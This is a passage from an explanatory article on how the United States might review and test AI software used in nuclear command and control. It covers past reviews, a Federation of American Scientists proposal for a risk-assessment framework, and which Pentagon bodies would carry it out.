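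The United States has carried out reviews of this kind before. One in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, recommended coded locks for missile submarines, which the navy later installed. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered another independent review, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and NC3. That was a year before ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers were unlikely to have had today's language models in mind. Periodic reviews would catch up with such changes, but even one every five years would be slow for software that suppliers replace several times a year.

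### A framework for assessing risk

The Federation of American Scientists published a more specific proposal by a fellow in one of its policy programmes. It calls for a standard method for assessing AI in nuclear systems, written jointly by Strategic Command, the Pentagon's policy and nuclear offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads. Requirements would be stricter where a failure could cause escalation. For example, software that models how a warhead ages would face fewer tests than software that helps judge whether an attack has begun, although a leak from the warhead model could still expose design secrets.

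The assessment would have three main parts. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents things, using data similar to what it would handle in service, which would often be secret. They would watch operators use it in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, they would attack the software and its operators with a range of known methods and record how both respond.

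Testing tired officers is a particularly good idea because most studies of automation bias have used volunteers with nothing at stake. But the proposal sets no pass mark, and testing against known attacks reveals little about attacks that an enemy has kept secret. It also focuses on individual AI systems, so it could miss a fault shared by two channels that each pass their tests.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would put the framework into practice with Strategic Command. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior defence and energy officials that approves requirements for nuclear weapons, or at least attend one of its subcommittees. The council can create subcommittees without a change in the law, so officials could do this quickly.

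The Pentagon had given no publicly known response to the framework or to NTI's call for AI-informed reviews by early December 2026. The model-assessment team that Congress ordered for the whole department is the closest official counterpart to the framework. The framework and the reviews would work better together. Strategic Command knows best how officers would use the software, but it has asked for AI to speed up its own work. Under the framework alone, it would help decide whether that AI was safe enough. Independent reviewers would have less reason to approve a system just because the command was waiting for it.
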